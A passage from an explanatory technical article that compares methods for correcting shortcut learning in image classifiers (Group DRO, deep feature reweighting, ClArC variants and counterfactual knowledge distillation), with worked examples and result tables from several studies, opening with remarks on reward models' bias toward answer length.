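Ye and colleagues' strongest claim is that PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery on RM-Bench, whereas rewards from standard training were strongly correlated with length. RM-Bench was not part of the training data, so the effect carried over to new examples. But the training loss directly penalised this kind of correlation, so the result has the same weakness as an improvement in attribution maps after a model has been trained on them. A near-zero correlation also doesn't rule out every kind of dependence. For example, a model that favoured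 medium-length answers over both short and long ones could use length without its rewards correlating with it.

The researchers also used the reward models to select answers from a language model with nine billion parameters, or to train that model. They report that PRISM's answers beat GPT-4's more often than those produced with three other reward models, including one with standard training, and that they stayed moderately long. This is better evidence than the correlations because it is about how the rewards affect a language model's answers.

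Zero correlation between reward and answer length may be the wrong target. Some questions need a long answer, and people may prefer longer answers partly because they are more complete. The surgical ink in the skin-cancer photographs was also informative, but a developer could justify ignoring it because it would be missing when the model was used. Every answer has a length, so someone has to decide how much of people's preference for longer answers is justified.

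## How do these methods compare with remedies that need no explanations?

The two standard alternatives, Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, use no explanations, but people have to label the shortcut in the images. Both work well when there are enough labelled counterexamples. When Delzer and Bender tested them with only a few counterexamples, methods based on explanations usually did better, though parts of the test favoured the explanation-based methods.

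### Training for the worst group

*Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, trains a model to do well on the group where it does worst. Someone labels the shortcut in every training image, and the software sorts the images into groups such as "waterbird on land". Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, whereas Group DRO minimises

max_g (average loss on group g)

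In the bird example from the first section, ordinary training favours the background-only model, whose average error is 2%, compared with 3% for the bird model. Group DRO favours the bird model, because the background-only model misclassifies every photograph in its worst group.

Training on only the worst group at each step can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight q_g and adjust it gradually:

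q_g ← q_g · e^(ηℓ_g), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

Here ℓ_g is the group's current loss and η is a step size. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.1 and 2. If η is 0.1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.55 after one step. If the losses stay the same, the weights are 0.13 and 0.87 after ten steps.

Group DRO's group weights make little difference once a network has memorised its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. On the celebrity photographs, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was no higher than ordinary training's. With a much heavier penalty on large parameters, which prevented memorisation, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for Group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training. On Waterbirds, the corresponding figures were 84.6% and 21.3%.

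Small groups are still easier to overfit, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the largest group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Much of the benefit comes from the labels themselves. In a separate comparison on Waterbirds, sampling every group equally often reached 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. But equal sampling didn't help on a language task, where it reached 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for Group DRO and 66.4% for ordinary training.

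### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that a network trained on Waterbirds reached 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the original test images and 93.7% when their backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. For another network, which had seen no birds on the wrong background in training, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

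This suggests that the problem is mainly in the last layer, which combines the network's features into a score. This layer works like the two-feature classifier from earlier sections, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, but with far more features. *Deep feature reweighting*, or DFR, keeps the features and retrains only the last layer's weights, using a small set of images with equally sized groups. The background doesn't predict the label in this set, so training tends to make w₂ small. Retraining takes minutes even for large networks.

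DFR can't help if the network never learned the proper evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder-to-recognise object in the bottom half. The learned features usually contained enough information to identify the object, except in a task where the object was a photographed car or truck and the digit predicted the label perfectly.

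Kirichenko and colleagues also found that retraining works much better when it uses images the network was not trained on. DFR takes the same number of images from each group, so the smallest group limits how many it can use. If only eight images of waterbirds on land are available, a balanced set with four groups has 32 images.

Both methods need human knowledge. Labelling a background as "water" or "land" is quicker than outlining a bird, and such labels can also describe a colour tint, but someone has to find the shortcut first. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) tested DFR with class labels in place of group labels. On the celebrity photographs, average accuracy was high but worst-group accuracy was low, so balancing the classes did not replace knowing the shortcut.

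### Correcting a direction inside the network

Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC, is a family of methods for finding the shortcut in the network's activations. People label which images contain the shortcut, and the software finds a direction that separates them from the others. One way to find this direction is to subtract the average activation of images without the shortcut from the average of those with it. If smiling faces with a bold watermark average (3, 2) and smiling faces with a faint one average (1, 2), the difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. All the images should come from the same class, because otherwise the direction could also represent the smile.

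P-ClArC, the projective version, adds a layer that changes each activation a to

a′ = a − ((a − z) · v)v

where v is the shortcut's direction and z is the average activation of images without the shortcut. If a is (3, 5), v is (1, 0) and z is (1, 2), the result is (1, 5). Concept ablation, described in the previous section, sets this component to zero, whereas P-ClArC gives it a typical value. Developers can then train the later layers further, but they have to freeze the earlier ones, or the network could learn to represent the shortcut in a different direction.

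The projection applies to every image and every class. It therefore also removes useful information if the shortcut's direction overlaps with the proper evidence.

RR-ClArC, where RR stands for "right reason", adds a penalty to the training loss instead:

L = cross-entropy + λ(∇ₐs(a) · v)²

Here s(a) is a combination of the class scores, and the gradient measures how much s(a) changes as the activation changes. The penalty resembles the one used by Ross and colleagues, but discourages sensitivity to a direction inside the network rather than to marked pixels. Developers can turn the penalty off for classes in which the feature is legitimate evidence.

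### Asking a teacher about altered images

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation*, or CFKD, doesn't need shortcut labels. It asks a teacher, ideally a human expert, to classify altered images:

1. Software changes an image as little as possible until the model's answer changes. An image generator keeps the result realistic.
2. The teacher decides which class the altered image shows.
3. If the teacher still sees the original class, the software adds the image to the training set with its original label.
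4. If the teacher agrees with the model's new answer, the software discards the image.
5. The model trains further on the enlarged set.

For example, the software might turn the forest behind a landbird into a lake, and the model might answer "waterbird". The teacher still sees a landbird, so the picture becomes a new example of a landbird on water. CAIPI, the method of altered copies described earlier, also adds such examples, but a person has to mark what to change. CFKD instead searches for a change that alters the model's answer. CFKD can therefore fill a group that has no training images, which Group DRO can't do.

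### The comparison by Delzer and Bender

Delzer and Bender tested all five methods on images with a known shortcut.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Boldness of a watermark |
| Blond | Does the person have blond hair? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast-cancer metastases? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
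| Follicles | Is an ovarian follicle growing or still at the earliest stage? | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four datasets had two versions, with 1,000 images per version. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, 98% of one class had the same shortcut value, while the other class was evenly split. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so its smallest group had eight images for training and two for validation. The follicle dataset has 1,507 images and a natural shortcut. Its smallest group had 93 training images.

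The researchers trained one ResNet-18 from scratch for each version and applied every correction to that network. On the symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network was 97.5% accurate on the validation images, but its average group accuracy (the mean of its accuracies in the four groups) was only 51.1% on the test images.

The table shows average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. All methods except CFKD received the true shortcut labels. The last row is calculated from the others.

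| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
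| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
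| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Average | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. Its lead was smaller on worst-group accuracy, where it came first on four datasets and RR-ClArC came first on three. Group DRO did about as well as P-ClArC on worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender treat average group accuracy as the main result because they used it to choose settings.

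The rival methods did best on the asymmetric Camelyon17 images, where CFKD did not improve average group accuracy and lowered accuracy on the worst group. DFR also came within about a point of CFKD on the follicle dataset, the only one with both a natural shortcut and a sizeable smallest group. But that test set has only about 150 images, so one or two of them could account for the difference.

### What happened when SpRAy supplied the labels?

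In practice, there may be no labels for the shortcut, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar attribution maps. They could get usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The table shows average group accuracy.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 | 64.2 | 76.1 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
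| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 | 59.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 76.1 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 68.8 | 83.9 |
| Average | 65.7 | 70.2 | 74.3 | 75.8 | 85.0 |
| Average with true labels | 69.6 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 85.0 |

SpRAy's labels were almost perfect for Squares but poor where the shortcut was subtler. It put 30 Smiling images into a group that should have had ten, and only 20% of them belonged there. It also grouped images by features the researchers were not looking for. Among some tissue images, it separated out those with a black bar across them, and it often sorted the Blond photographs by background colour.

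Even these results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the groups by hand. They knew what the shortcut was, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same groups.

### How fair was the comparison?

Bender helped develop both CFKD and the software that altered the images, which is a reason to want an independent test. However, the researchers mostly used default settings for CFKD and searched much more widely for good ClArC settings.

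CFKD also had an unusually good teacher, because the study replaced the human expert with a model trained on a balanced version of each dataset. The other methods received accurate shortcut labels for the biased images, but no help from such a model. A human teacher might know as much but would make different mistakes, and the study can't show how much those would matter.

Group DRO was at a disadvantage because it was used to repair trained networks, whereas developers normally use it to train a model from the start. Seven of the nine networks already classified every training image correctly, and Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO performed poorly in that situation. Delzer and Bender did use a strong penalty on large weights, but they think the low starting losses still limited the method.

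DFR had a similar problem. To give every method the same data, the researchers reused training images for DFR instead of holding some back. This gave DFR 32 images for every dataset except the follicle one, and in most cases the network already classified them all correctly. On the follicle dataset, DFR had 372 images, of which the network classified only 81.6% correctly, and the correction worked well.

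These conditions are realistic for someone who discovers a shortcut after training and has no more data. They don't show how well Group DRO and DFR work when a developer plans for them in advance.

The division between methods with and without explanations is also not strict. When people supply the shortcut labels, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC don't need an explanation of any prediction. They then use the same kind of information as Group DRO but apply it differently. Only CFKD depends on explanations throughout, because each altered image is itself an explanation that shows what would change the model's answer.

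The study didn't include Ross and colleagues' "right for the right reasons" loss or CAIPI, so it doesn't show whether masks drawn by people would have done better. It also used one network per dataset, which makes small differences unreliable. Its strongest evidence is for the narrower claim that, when a group has only eight examples, creating more can work better than giving extra weight to those eight.

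### Why is it hard to choose the settings?

Developers choose settings for most of these methods by comparing results on validation images. If those images contain the same shortcut as the training images, models that use it tend to have higher average accuracy. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a model, gives extra weight to the images it got wrong, and trains again, so it needs no group labels for training. But its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs fell sharply when the researchers chose settings by average validation accuracy. They still needed group labels for validation images to choose good settings, although a twentieth of the original validation set was enough.

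Group labels are not much help in choosing settings if the smallest group has only two validation images. Suppose a poor setting produces a model that classifies only 30% of waterbirds on land correctly. That model has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. If a developer tries 100 such settings and their results are independent, about nine will look perfect. A good setting that gets 80% right has only a 64% chance of looking perfect. Trying more settings therefore gives the developer more chances to choose a bad one.

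In Delzer and Bender's experiments, validation results did not always identify the best setting. On the asymmetric Blond images, P-ClArC generalised best when applied at the sixth layer, but validation accuracy was highest at the first, so they chose the first. On the follicles, P-ClArC scored 78.3% with SpRAy's faulty labels and 76.6% with the true ones. Computing the direction differently would have raised the score with true labels to 81.1%, but results on the validation images didn't favour that setting.

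RR-ClArC was especially vulnerable because it has many settings, and small changes to them could have large effects. On the Smiling images with SpRAy labels, one of the 20 combinations of settings with the best validation scores would have worked about as well as the best model with true labels, but the researchers had no way to identify it and ended up with 57.0%. Group DRO had only one setting to tune, which probably made its results steadier.

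Some methods choose settings without group labels. CFKD uses the share of altered images on which the teacher agrees with the model's new answer. This share approaches 100% if the model changes its answer only when the class has changed. The share also depends on the teacher's judgement and on how well the software alters the images. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) proposes that software sort the validation images into environments and choose the model with the highest accuracy in its worst environment. This can work only if the environments differ in how strongly the shortcut predicts the label.

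### What do other comparisons show?

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, compared the group-label methods with training on edited images, using larger standard datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts for predicting the type of car.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Celebrity photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
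| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | not available |
| Edits by an image generator | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

DFR did far better here than in Delzer and Bender's study. Exact edits did even better, but they are possible only because these images were assembled from separate parts. Edits by an image generator, which are closer to what CFKD uses, did worse than DFR on all three datasets. The generator's edits rarely damaged the object, but on the bird and car images only 14–43% of accepted edits changed the type of background.

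The result was different when the worst groups were almost empty. Alavi added four shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. A training set of 8,000 images should then contain about 0.05 images in which all four shortcuts are misleading (0.05⁴ × 8,000). Group DRO reached 34.4% worst-group accuracy and DFR 43.6%, while exact edits reached 71.3%. This supports the idea that creating examples helps most when real counterexamples are missing.

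The edits have to be correct, though. In a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut, Alavi edited only the backgrounds, then pasted a bird of the other class into 5% of the edited images without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A CFKD teacher who overlooked a real change of class would introduce the same kind of error. When the edits covered both shortcuts, the model tolerated more mistakes.

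The same experiment showed that fixing one shortcut can make a model more vulnerable to another. Without any edits, the model was right on 97.3% of images in which only the watermark was misleading. After Alavi edited the backgrounds, this fell to 93.5%, because the background no longer helped to outweigh the watermark. Delzer and Bender's datasets each had one intended shortcut, so their study couldn't measure this effect.

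Alavi was also testing their own new method and reports that AI assistants helped design the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. Independent replication would therefore be valuable here too.

Some comparisons find little advantage in any specialised method. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that well-tuned ordinary training matched or beat methods designed for fairness across seven datasets, and that no method was best on all of them. But the study selected the ordinary models by one criterion and the specialised ones by another, which makes the comparison less direct. Random changes to the training images, which were not designed to remove a bias, also improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets.

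*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) cites earlier evidence that simply balancing the classes greatly improves worst-group accuracy on some datasets. This requires no knowledge of the shortcut, but it wouldn't have helped with the datasets that Delzer and Bender constructed, because their classes were already the same size.

However, ordinary training is not a safe default. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), its AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.25 on every dataset when the spurious correlation was absent from the test data. Specialised methods can also lose their advantage as the shift grows. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) measured how much medical predictions depended on patients' age. For a method that trains a network to hide age from its features, this dependence rose from 21.7% with no shift to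 32.2% with the strongest shift. The average for ordinary training was 32.3%.

### What does each method need from people?

| Method | What people have to supply | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | A shortcut label for every training and validation image | Examples of every group |
| DFR | Shortcut labels for a small balanced set and for validation | Examples of every group, preferably unseen in training |
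| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | Shortcut labels for a representative sample and for validation | Images with and without the shortcut in at least one class |
| CFKD | A judgement on the class of each altered image | Enough images to train a realistic image generator |

Group labels probably take the least effort when the shortcut is already known and easy to see. By contrast, CFKD needs a teacher who can recognise the class, but the teacher doesn't have to name the shortcut.

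The teacher's work can take hours, though. Delzer and Bender generated four altered versions of each training and validation image, or about 4,000 for a set of 1,000 images. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 11 hours to judge them.

Judging some images also requires an expert. When CFKD failed on the asymmetric tissue images, Delzer and Bender inspected the altered versions and found them plausible. But they lacked the training in pathology to tell whether the changes affected the diagnosis, so they couldn't work out why the method had failed.
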